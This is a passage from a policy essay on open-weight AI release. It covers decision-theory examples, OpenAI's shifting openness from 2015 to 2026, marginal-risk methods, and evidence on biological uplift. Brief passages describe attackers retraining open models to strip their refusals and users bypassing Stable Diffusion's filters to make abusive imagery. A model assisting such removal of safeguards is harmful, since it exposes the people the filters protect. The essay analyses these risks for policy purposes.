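A rival can make that decision irrelevant by publishing first. Suppose there is a one-half chance that another developer will publish an equivalent model towards the end of the first period. If it does, and such models are dangerous, misuse will cause a loss of 300 whatever the first developer does. Waiting is then worth 14 − 300p, since the first period brings 4 and the second brings 10, minus the expected loss. If no rival publishes, waiting is still worth 14 − 6p. The average is 14 − 153p, so waiting is better than opening now only if p is above about 4%.

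So the rival's likely release cancels the effect of learning. The developer still loses just as much by waiting, but gets the protection only half the time. More generally, the cut-off is 2% divided by the chance that no rival will publish. If a rival release is 75% likely, the cut-off is about 8%, and at 90% it is about 20%.

The cut-off also depends on when the rival publishes. If the rival publishes at the start of the period, people get the benefits of an open model straight away, and the first developer's delay deprives them of nothing. The cut-off then stays at about 2%, because the developer's choice makes a difference only when no rival publishes. The higher cut-off applies when the rival publishes later, so that the delay deprives people of those benefits for a while and then fails to protect them.

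The measured lag between open-weight and closed models gives some idea of how long a useful delay can be. If open models match closed ones on cyber skills after four to seven months, a frontier developer that waits a year will probably see an equivalent open model released first. Three months of rigorous testing would finish before open models caught up. The lag is an average, though, and a developer with an unusually capable model may have longer.

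When several developers make this adjustment, they may all publish even though they would all do better by waiting. Suppose two developers each have a model with a 3% chance of being dangerous. If each is sure the other will wait, waiting is worth 13.8 and publishing 11, so both wait. If each thinks the other is as likely as not to publish, waiting is worth only about 9.4, so both publish. They care equally about the harm in both cases, and only their expectations differ. Gollier and Treich (2003) reach a related conclusion, that precaution is unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy. An agreement to wait could help if each developer could check that the other was keeping to it. Without such an agreement, a developer that wants to publish anyway can use the possibility that its rivals will publish as an excuse, so outsiders should ask what evidence it has about their plans.

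### Why expected learning can favour less caution

Releasing one set of weights is an all-or-nothing choice, but many other risks grow by degrees. For those risks, the prospect of learning more doesn't always favour restraint today.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, imagine a society that consumes a possibly toxic good in two periods. The damage depends on how much has built up from both periods, as with carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Between the periods, researchers learn something about how toxic the good is. Should people consume less in the first period if they expect better research?

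The prospect of better research has two opposing effects on how much people consume today. Better research lets people adjust their later consumption to the actual danger, so they can expect to be better off and have less reason to make sacrifices now. Gollier and colleagues call this a wealth effect. But better research also makes people's later plans depend more on what it finds, so their future is harder to predict today. The precautionary effect is that people who respond to an uncertain future by saving will consume less now.

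Which effect is stronger depends on how people value consumption. Let v(x) be the value they place on consuming x. Risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how quickly the value of an extra unit falls as they consume more. Prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly uncertainty about the future makes them save. Better information leads to more caution today only if prudence is at least twice risk aversion, P ≥ 2A.

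For a family of preferences that economists often use, A is γ/x and P is (γ + 1)/x, where the constant γ is relative risk aversion. The condition is then γ ≤ 1. At exactly 1, people value a 10% rise in consumption equally whether they are rich or poor, and expecting to learn more doesn't change what they do today. Below 1, they value the rise more when they are rich, and expecting to learn more makes them more cautious. Above 1, they value it more when they are poor, and expecting to learn more makes them less cautious. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, so the evidence on preferences doesn't show which case applies. For preferences outside a somewhat wider family, the condition is sufficient only if the risk is small or has only two possible levels.

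Irreversibility strengthens the case for caution, but not always enough to justify waiting. Gollier and colleagues ran simulations with and without a limit that stops people from removing the toxic stock faster than it decays. With γ at 0.5, going from no information to the best information cut first-period consumption from 10 to 4 without the limit, and to less than 2 with it. With γ at 2, better information raised consumption without the limit, while with the limit some improvements in information lowered consumption and others raised it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

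The simpler argument from 1974 is the better guide for a single release if the developer is roughly risk-neutral. The condition on prudence matters more when a government is deciding how much exposure to allow over several years, such as how many powerful open models to tolerate while researchers study their effects. In that case, expecting to learn more soon isn't enough by itself to justify restraint.

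### How much a passed test should reassure

In practice a developer learns from imperfect tests. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that its model starts with a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that dangerous models pass its test 20% of the time and safe ones 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous, and 20 of those pass. Of the 900 safe models, 810 pass. So 20 of the 830 models that pass are dangerous, or about 2.4%.

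If the developer runs the test during the first period, it will have one period left when it decides, and it should publish the model only if the risk is below 2%. Passing one test doesn't quite bring the risk that low. If the developer added a second, independent test, 4 dangerous models and 729 safe ones would pass both. The risk for a model that passes both is therefore about 0.5%, and the developer should publish it.

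In this example, a test has no value if the developer can run only one. A failure raises the risk to 47%, and a pass still leaves it above the cut-off, so the developer keeps the model closed either way. Running two tests raises the value of waiting from 8 to about 11.2, compared with 13.4 for perfect knowledge. A test has option value only if some result would change the decision, so it helps to work out beforehand what the developer would do after each result.

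The calculation depends heavily on the two tests being independent. Of the 20 dangerous models that pass the first test, an independent second test catches 16. But if both tests examine the model only as the developer would publish it, they would both miss a model that becomes dangerous only after an attacker retrains it to remove its refusals. The second test has to catch at least 6 of the 20 to bring the risk below 2%, and it may catch none if it has the same weaknesses as the first. The developer would learn more from a test that tries a different kind of attack than from repeating a test the model has already passed.

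The pass rates are also uncertain, because nobody has a large collection of models known to be dangerous on which to check a test. If dangerous models actually pass half the time, two independent passes leave a risk of 3.3%, and the developer that published because of them has made a mistake.

### What a harmless record proves

A defender of open release might point to experience instead of tests, and argue that developers have published many models without causing a catastrophe. Doctors interpret records like this with the "rule of three", which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends to surgeons who report a series of operations without a death. If a complication hasn't occurred in n patients, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the fact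 that if each patient has a probability p of the complication, the chance that none of the n patients has it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when p is 3/n.

Suppose developers have published 60 models much like a new one, and none has led to a catastrophe. The upper limit on the chance of catastrophe is then 5% per release, which is above every cut-off in the two-period example without a rival. It would take 150 releases without a catastrophe to bring the limit down to 2%.

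Even that treats the releases as independent trials, which they aren't. If only a few groups would attempt a catastrophic attack, and none of them happened to try during those years, the 60 releases amount to far fewer than 60 trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging medical evidence, adds that a report of no harmful events means little unless you know how thoroughly the researchers looked, at how many patients and for how long. Someone may misuse a published model years after its release, and the victims of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used one.

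The bound also applies only to further trials of the same kind. If all 60 models were too weak to help anybody build a biological weapon, their record would be spotless no matter how dangerous a stronger model might be. A medical example shows when past experience is evidence about a new case. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, consider a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 0.15% of patients, while the new one has caused none in 167. Under the rule of three, the new agent's risk could still be as high as 1.8%, twelve times that of the old one. But if doctors start by assuming that the two agents are probably about equally risky, the 95% upper limit on the new agent's risk falls to 0.11%.

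That assumption is reasonable for two agents that do the same job, but much less so for an AI model whose new abilities are the reason for concern. The developer of such a model needs to base a starting estimate on tests and expert knowledge of the threat, rather than simply adopting the record of weaker models.

Treating the upper limit as the actual probability would also be a mistake. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn girl, the daughter of one of them, who was the first to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three as a cautious estimate of the false-positive rate would have put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%. A fuller analysis put it at 5.3%, so the apparently cautious estimate made the disorder look less likely. Similarly, a developer that put the 5% limit into the release calculation would withhold its model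 only because the record was short, without any evidence that the model was dangerous.

### Effects that appear only in use

Tests before release share a deeper limitation, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they can't foresee most of its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is part of everyday life and changing it is slow and expensive. This problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, is particularly severe for open weights, because the developer loses control of them on the day of release, well before most of the effects appear.

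Economists disagree about whether to slow the adoption of AI while society is still learning about its harms. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that learns about the risks of misuse over time, and find that it should adopt the technology gradually, typically starting slowly and speeding up. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, replies that the answer depends on how regulators learn. If they can learn about harms only by watching people use AI, they learn nothing by waiting, and faster adoption lets society get both the benefits and the knowledge sooner. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial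 intelligence*, a summary of his work, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use.

Gans's argument is strongest when people can reverse the adoption if it goes badly. It is therefore a good argument for letting many people use a closed model, which the developer can still change or withdraw, but a weaker one for publishing the weights. Collingridge similarly advised societies to proceed by trial and error, taking small steps, using technologies flexible enough to correct, and limiting the damage from mistakes. He also wanted decisions to stay decentralised, which open weights support better than services run by a few companies.

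Wide use of a closed model can show how students cheat with it, which jobs it changes and what misusers ask for, but not what people would do with a copy they could retrain in private. To find that out, the developer could lend the weights to researchers under contract, but researchers are unlikely to behave like criminals. The developer could also study what people have done with weaker open models, but it would then have to judge how much of that applies to a stronger one.

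## How did precaution come to justify closed development?

The developer in those invented examples cares only about total benefits and losses. A real AI company can also make money by keeping its weights private, so it may give a safety reason for something it would have done anyway. OpenAI is the best case for trying to separate the two motives. It began by promising openness and explained most of its later changes in public, and a lawsuit by its co-founder Elon Musk has exposed many of its leaders' private messages.

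### The founding promise

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it would strongly encourage researchers to publish their papers and code and would share any patents with the world, but it made no promise about model weights.

OpenAI's founders feared that one company would control a very powerful AI, and they saw openness partly as a precaution against this. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 message in which Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later, in an email that PC Gamer quotes, he proposed using AI for "individual empowerment" and called this distributed future the one that "seems the safest".

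The promise apparently had an exception for safety from the start. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reprinted the announcement for the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with dangerous technologies. In that copy, AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website lacks "safely".

OpenAI's leaders were discussing the exception within a month. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, emailed Musk to warn that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world, and recommended the blog post *Should AI Be Open?*. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, summarised the post for Musk in a thread that Internal Tech Emails (2026) reproduces. The post considers a "hard takeoff", in which an AI's abilities grow extremely fast. It argues that if this can happen, and if a safe AI is harder to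 build than an unsafe one, publishing everything makes it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe one.

Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building such an AI. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that OpenAI could keep the science to itself. He thought sharing everything was still right in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

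So OpenAI's leaders had a safety reason for closing later and a practical reason for staying open in the meantime. Their evidence for the danger was a thought experiment, because nobody had built anything close to the AI they were discussing. In a post about Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) quoted the email to show that Musk had accepted a less open future, but the quotation in the main text stops just before the remark about recruitment.

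Musk sued OpenAI for betraying what he described as a shared vision of a non-profit working for humanity. At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer told jurors that no record existed of a promise to Musk to open-source everything (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never settled the matter (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal.

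### Openness and the race

Outside OpenAI, people concerned about AI safety also disagreed about openness. In *Clopen AI*, an overview of the debate, Krakovna (2016) notes that many people feared that the power to create advanced AI would be concentrated in a few hands. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most careful case against openness, although he did not oppose it in general.

Bostrom (2017) argues in *Strategic implications of openness in AI development* that more openness is probably good for society in the short term. In the longer term, sharing safety methods and goals still looks good to him, but sharing source code, scientific results and possibly capabilities could make the race to build advanced AI closer. A laboratory two years ahead of its rivals could spend a year making its system safe and still finish first. If it had published its work and its rivals were a month behind,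 it would lose the race by spending that year on safety. Bostrom worried that winning might then become incompatible with any safety method that causes delay or limits performance.

Unlike the argument in the 2016 emails, this one does not depend on anyone being unscrupulous. Well-meaning laboratories could cut corners simply because others were close behind. The argument was based on reasoning about incentives rather than evidence from any AI system, and Bostrom called the analysis preliminary.

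OpenAI soon made a distinction similar to his in its policy. Its Charter, published in April 2018, says that safety and security concerns will probably reduce OpenAI's traditional publishing, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards will become more important. The Charter also expresses concern about a competitive race that leaves developers no time for safety precautions.

OpenAI's Charter gives no commercial reason for publishing less, but OpenAI had one. It later said it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year, far more than it could raise as a non-profit, and that by the end of that year its leaders had decided to create a for-profit company. Investors would want that company to have something to sell. The Charter mentions only a need for "substantial resources", and neither it nor the published emails show how much that need influenced the passage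 on publishing.

### The staged release of GPT-2

Ten months later, OpenAI withheld a model because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk, such as fake news, spam and phishing emails. OpenAI had trained the model, GPT-2, on 40 gigabytes of internet text to predict the next word, and found that it could write coherent paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but offered only a much smaller version for download, as "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

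OpenAI's main evidence that GPT-2 was dangerous was the quality of its writing. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern describes being shocked by one sample, a news story about unicorns that spoke English. In 2016, the intern had looked through an earlier dialogue model's output for a single plausible sentence. But good writing is only indirect evidence of danger, and OpenAI had not shown that GPT-2 would help a propagandist who could already hire cheap writers.

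OpenAI published the weights in four steps over about nine months:

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Size compared with the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | About a twelfth |
| May | 355 million | About a quarter |
| 20 August | 774 million | About half |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Full model |

Four outside groups studied GPT-2 in the meantime. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found its articles. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute tested whether extremists could use it for propaganda. The University of Oregon studied its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well software could detect text from retrained versions of the model.

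OpenAI said the Cornell results made it more inclined to release the full model. It reported that readers gave the full model's articles an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the model half its size and 6.07 for the one a quarter of its size. Since the half-size model was already public, publishing the full one would make fake articles only slightly more convincing. The release is an early example of a decision that depended on marginal risk.

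Other findings were less reassuring. The Middlebury researchers retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on detection alone. But when OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but no one using it that way. It added that it couldn't be aware of every threat and that a determined group could build a similar model itself.

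### A mistake or a cheap test?

Many researchers objected from the beginning. VentureBeat reported that outsiders could not fully verify or replicate OpenAI's results without the full model. EFF, a digital-rights organisation, took no side on whether OpenAI should have withheld it, but criticised the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Other critics accused OpenAI of generating hype, and headlines about AI that was "too dangerous to release" did bring it a lot of attention.

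The online magazine The Gradient published essays on both sides: *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* asked for the weights, while *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold them, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that researchers have to consider the effects of what they release. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made a case for release, mainly because its author thought that side had received too little careful attention, but did not say that OpenAI was wrong.

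Altman (2026) later sided with the critics about the danger, calling OpenAI's nervousness about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" in *Our principles*. But he also credits that worry with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, its strategy of releasing more capable systems step by step and learning from how people use them.

The delay could still have been right even though the model turned out to be harmless. A developer can be right to wait even if it thinks its model is almost certainly safe, provided that waiting does little harm and is likely to teach it something. The delay did some harm, because for months researchers could study only weaker versions and had to trust OpenAI's account of the best one. But hospitals and ministries were not waiting to build on the model, and OpenAI released the full weights within nine months.

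OpenAI learned less than its confident release might suggest. The Cornell study produced useful evidence because a different result could have changed the decision. The absence of known misuse was weaker evidence, because successful propagandists avoid detection and the public had only had the half-size model for eleven weeks when OpenAI released the full one. OpenAI also never published a level of misuse at which it would have stopped, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the final release was ever in doubt.

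The delay was also becoming less useful as a precaution. In August, two recent Brown University graduates published their own model the same size as GPT-2, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. After that, withholding GPT-2 did very little to keep attackers from getting a model of that size.

The staged release therefore looks like a reasonable test with few drawbacks that OpenAI explained badly. Commercial motives explain it less well. OpenAI set up its for-profit company in March 2019 and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July, yet OpenAI still released the full model for free in November. OpenAI may have enjoyed the publicity, but it is unclear from the record whether it wanted publicity when it decided to stage the release.

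### Selling access to GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest GPT-2. This time OpenAI kept the weights private and sold access through an API, its first commercial product.

OpenAI gave both kinds of reason openly. In a comment to the US government, OpenAI (2024) quotes its 2020 explanation of the decision, which said that selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. It also said that an API would let it respond to misuse and that, because it couldn't predict how people would use the model, it seemed "inherently safer" to start with an API and broaden access over time. The safety reason is an argument from irreversibility. It required much less evidence than OpenAI had gathered on GPT-2, because it relied on OpenAI not knowing how the model would be used.

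Either reason would have been enough to choose an API, so we can't tell from the announcement which one decided the matter. OpenAI's investors were pushing in the same direction. Heath (2026), in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*, describes a filing about the first Microsoft deal in which Musk's lawyers say that Microsoft's board had approved $2 billion but invested only half of it, hoping the smaller sum would "press OpenAI to commercialize". Musk's lawyers were trying to prove that money drove OpenAI, so their account is not neutral.

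Closed release also had real safety benefits. OpenAI says that it and Microsoft later detected and disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through its services. OpenAI could not have done this if the hackers had been running downloaded weights. It is less clear how much harm this prevented, because OpenAI said when it announced the operation that GPT-4 gave hackers only limited help beyond existing tools.

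By 2022 OpenAI's leaders were considering publishing a model about as capable as GPT-3, and their private reasons were largely commercial. Their rival Stability AI was winning over developers with open models. In an email to the board that October (reproduced in Willison, 2026), Altman suggested releasing a language model that could run on consumer hardware before Stability or someone else did. He wrote that this would discourage others from publishing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Heath quotes text messages from the same year in which Sutskever worried that OpenAI's open-source plans did not go far enough "to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, another OpenAI executive, wanted to give the technology to as many people as possible and thought this would also help OpenAI keep its lead. But she objected to rushing out a model merely because Stability was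 about to publish one.

These messages show that a company can use openness, like secrecy, against its competitors. They also suggest that by late 2022 Altman no longer thought a GPT-3-level model was too dangerous to publish. Even so, OpenAI published no open-weight language model that year or for nearly three years afterwards.

### What OpenAI kept secret about GPT-4

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld much more than the weights. Its technical report left out the model's size and design, the hardware and computing power used, and how OpenAI had built the training data and trained the model. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models.

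The usual argument from misuse doesn't support this secrecy very well. Somebody who knows how many parameters GPT-4 has still can't run it or remove its refusals. The details would mainly help other laboratories build something similar, so the safety argument has to be closer to Bostrom's, which is that sharing technical knowledge makes the race closer or eventually puts dangerous systems in more hands. But a company also has commercial reasons to slow down its competitors. Either motive would lead OpenAI to keep the same details secret, so its conduct isn't evidence for one over the other.

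Sutskever told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason" as competition, though he expected that to change as models became capable of causing great harm. This is unusually direct evidence that OpenAI withheld GPT-4's details mainly for competitive reasons and partly as a precaution, although it is the view of only one of the people responsible.

### The case for withholding some models

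A few months later a large group of researchers, many of them outside the AI companies, made the fullest case for closing some models. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) accepted that open-sourcing had so far brought substantial net benefits for most software and AI, but argued that some models likely to appear in the near future might be so dangerous that they should not be published, "at least not initially".

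The proposal specifies all three parts of a precautionary rule. The relevant damage is significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society, for example through biological weapons or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The knowledge condition is a rigorous risk assessment, which must consider what someone could make the model do by retraining it. The remedy is to withhold the weights for now and look for safer ways to get the benefits of openness, such as staged release or special access for researchers and auditors. A developer might publish the model later if society becomes more resilient or safeguards improve.

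The most important disagreement with advocates of open source is over whether openness helps attackers or defenders more. With ordinary software, it tends to favour defenders, because many people can find and fix flaws. Seger and colleagues give several reasons to expect the opposite with highly capable models. Flaws in a model take a lot of work to understand and are often difficult to fix. Attackers can remove the model's safeguards and train it in new dangerous skills, and they have every reason not to install a fix.

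These are good reasons to doubt the analogy with software, but they don't establish how dangerous any particular model is. Seger and colleagues concede the models of 2023 arguably fell short of the threshold for the most extreme risks. Their case depended on a forecast, supported by early signs of dangerous abilities and the speed of progress. They also say laboratories had restricted access because of both competitive concerns and worries about misuse. Their argument is easier to separate from commercial motives than OpenAI's, because they propose restrictions only above a certain level of danger and want governments to enforce them.

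OpenAI took a similar position in its March 2024 response to a US government request for views on open weights. It supported both open weights and APIs, and said that developers of the most expensive models should assess catastrophic risks before either kind of release. For an open release, it said, the tests should cover the ways an attacker could feasibly modify the model. It argued that makers of cheaper models should be exempt from these assessments, because their models appeared much less risky and the tests might use up a large part of their budgets.

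OpenAI also conceded in the comment that the weaker protection available for open weights had "limited consequences" at the time, since even its most capable models did not rate as especially risky. Its own study had found that GPT-4 posed no significant marginal risk of helping people create biological threats. On this evidence, fear of catastrophe was not a strong reason to keep GPT-4 closed in early 2024. OpenAI's ability to disrupt lesser misuse and the revenue were better reasons. OpenAI said it could neither rule out catastrophic risks from future models nor be certain they were imminent.

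OpenAI's proposed rule also suited its business. If an assessment found a serious risk, a developer selling access could respond with filters and monitoring, while one publishing weights might have no adequate safeguard and have to delay release until society was better prepared. The benefit to OpenAI doesn't make the rule wrong, because the difference in safeguards is real.

### Meta and OpenAI change course

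Meta was then the most prominent defender of open release. In July 2024 it published Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that open models would be safer because more people could examine them. He also argued that large institutions running models at scale would have the advantage over small-time misusers. In his view, keeping the weights private would do little to stop hostile states, whose spies could steal them, but would deprive smaller companies and universities of the technology.

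The argument about theft is strongest if thieves can get the weights quickly. If stealing them takes a year, keeping the model closed still gives defenders a year. The argument about scrutiny has the problem that Seger and colleagues describe, because finding a flaw in a downloaded model doesn't remove it from everyone's copies.

Zuckerberg was frank about Meta's commercial interests. Meta's business did not rely on selling access to models, so giving them away cost it less than it would have cost OpenAI. Open models could also help Meta avoid depending on a competitor's closed technology. But he had said in an interview that April that Meta wouldn't publish a model if its abilities changed in a way that made publishing it irresponsible.

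OpenAI, meanwhile, was moving toward open release. In early 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek had impressed the industry with an open-weight reasoning model, someone asked Altman on Reddit about releasing weights. According to Willison (2025), Altman replied that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, but that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and changing the strategy wasn't the highest priority.

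That August OpenAI published gpt-oss in two sizes, after delaying the release for further safety tests. According to Fortune (2025), this was OpenAI's first open model since GPT-2, although the company had published the weights of narrower systems for images and speech. Altman said he wanted to get AI "into the hands of the most people possible". Competition from DeepSeek and others also gave OpenAI a commercial reason for the release. OpenAI gave up little by releasing gpt-oss, because it kept the more capable GPT-5 closed.

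Meta had begun to retreat from open release by then. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source, because very advanced AI would raise new safety concerns. Meta also had more reason to want a return on its next model, since the previous Llama models had disappointed many developers and it was spending heavily on a new laboratory. It released that model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 only through its own services, and published an open-weight version six months later. The delay could have been for safety testing or to protect a commercial lead while it lasted.

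In the same month, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing cyber abilities that outside tests confirmed, and Altman set out OpenAI's principles. They include being cautious while the effects are uncertain and "relaxing constraints with more evidence". OpenAI relaxed its constraints in this way with GPT-2, but it was much slower with GPT-3. By August 2025 it still hadn't published GPT-3's weights, almost three years after Altman proposed releasing a model of similar ability. By then better open models were available and hardly anyone needed GPT-3, so keeping the weights secret did little harm but also little for safety.

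## What does the evidence say about the added risk of open weights?

By early 2024, Seger et al. and OpenAI both wanted developers to assess the most serious risks before publishing the weights of a highly capable model. Much of that assessment concerns marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what already exists.

Researchers have gathered three kinds of evidence about the added risk of open weights. They measure ability by testing a model on its own, and uplift by comparing people who have a model with people who don't. They also document harm that has already happened. These kinds of evidence can indicate different levels of risk, because a model may do well on tests without helping anyone much, and the people it could help to do harm may never try.

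### A six-step method

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from computer security to estimate marginal risk. They applied its six steps to several threats, including fake sexual images of real people. Most of the team were academics, but some worked for organisations that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face.

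| Step | What the analyst has to work out | Fake sexual images, as of early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | Individuals and online groups make images of public figures and people they know |
| Existing risk | How much of this harm happens without open models | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping tools, and one Telegram bot made over 100,000 such images |
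| Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Platforms can remove the images, but the software has spread widely |
| Evidence of marginal risk | What open models add | A user can train a model to depict a particular person, and non-experts can then use it easily |
| Ease of defence | Whether new defences could make up for the added risk | Nobody can recall models that run on a laptop, but platforms can act against specially trained versions and against the images |
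| Uncertainty and assumptions | What the conclusion depends on | Better safeguards on future models won't stop misuse of the old ones |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk here and that defending against it would be hard. They reached the opposite conclusion about software that searches other software for security flaws. Attackers already had automated tools for that, there was no known case of malicious use of an open model for it, and defenders could use the same models with better access to their own systems. Publishing weights is equally irreversible in both cases, but the added risk is very different.

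The conclusion about security flaws is now badly out of date. One of its examples was Llama 2, an open model from 2023, finding a mistake in a few lines of code. The simulated network attacks that AISI uses today are much harder than that, and GLM-5.3 can do far more.

The team also used the six steps to review seven earlier studies, one for each type of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. The most common gap was in the evidence of marginal risk. A study of biological weapons, for example, didn't compare the model's answers with what people could find online. A study of propaganda showed that models made propaganda cheaper to write, but it didn't show whether the propaganda would work or whether writing was a large part of the cost of spreading it. Seger and colleagues offered no evidence that open models had contributed to any cyberattack.

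Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that an incomplete study may still be correct, but isn't enough on its own to show that open models increase the risk. How much that matters depends on the knowledge condition in the precautionary rule. Six of the seven studies don't justify withholding weights if the rule requires measured uplift, but some of them might if it requires only a credible route to serious harm.

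The method also omits things a developer needs to know before deciding whether to release a model. It doesn't compare the added risk with the benefits of openness or include what people lose when a developer withholds a model, and it can't cover threats that nobody has thought of.

### Harm that people have documented

The clearest documented harm from open models is sexual imagery. In August 2022, Stability AI released the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, with filters against such images. Users easily got around the filters because they had the weights. People soon used modified versions to make large amounts of pornography, including images that looked like real people who hadn't consented. A company with a closed image model can at least enforce its rules against this, although its filters sometimes fail too.

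The only complete study of the seven was about child sexual abuse material. Thiel and colleagues (2023) found that less than 1% of the material on forums dedicated to it was photorealistic and computer-generated, but that most of the computer-generated material came from versions of Stable Diffusion. Even a small share can do serious damage, because offenders can train a model on images of a child they have already abused, which victimises the child again, and investigators looking for children in danger have to sort through more and more lifelike fakes. These findings date from 2023, so they are weak evidence of the scale of the problem today.

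There is much less evidence about fraud. One of the seven studies found that language models could cheaply write scam emails tailored to each victim. But email services already filter out many scams, whether a person or a model wrote them, and the study didn't examine whether open models help criminals get past the filters. Criminals had also advertised AI hacking tools on the dark web, but Kapoor and colleagues couldn't tell whether these relied on open models.

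A tally of known incidents would probably understate the risk of open models, because a company can count the accounts it bans from a closed model, but nobody can keep such a count for downloaded copies.

### A baseline that keeps rising

Marginal risk has a weakness as a guide to policy, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 attempts at some harmful task succeeds today, and that each new open model raises the success rate by a quarter. After ten releases, about 9 in 1,000 attempts would succeed. Each developer could truthfully say that its model made only a modest difference, even though the ten models together raised the success rate about ninefold.

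If people can easily get dangerous help from closed models, releasing an open model adds less risk. Kapoor and colleagues are right that analysts shouldn't assume closed models are safe and should check how well their safeguards work. But the worse those safeguards are, the easier it is to justify publishing a dangerous model. A company that sells a poorly protected closed model could cite it as a reason to release an open one.

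Today's baseline is still right for some purposes. A single developer can't undo earlier releases, so to judge what its own decision will change, it should compare its model with what people already have. A government that can set rules for all developers is effectively deciding about the whole series of releases, so it should also compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools people had in a particular year, and decide how much total increase in risk it will accept.

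### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Models have done very well on biology tests for some time. In early 2025, OpenAI's closed model o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Zhang, in the Tsinghua project on threat actors, reports that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, and that the best Chinese open models did about as well.

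Models also help novices with computer-based biology problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026; a different Zhang) recruited 57 people with little biology experience and gave them up to 13 hours for the hardest problems. Those with access to several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four question sets with expert scores, the novices with models also beat experts who used only the internet.

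The blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that the scores behind the multiplier were low, with accuracy at about 5% without the models and 17% with them. The raw ratio is about 3.4, but the novices with models still got most answers wrong. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so people who learn to use them well could gain more. Nearly 90% of participants also reported little trouble getting information relevant to misuse, despite the safeguards. If closed models provided this information that easily in 2025, releasing an equally capable open model would have added less risk.

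UK AISI also studied a task closer to laboratory work, which was writing a protocol for recreating a virus. Non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, which covers AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. They would still have to carry out the protocol.

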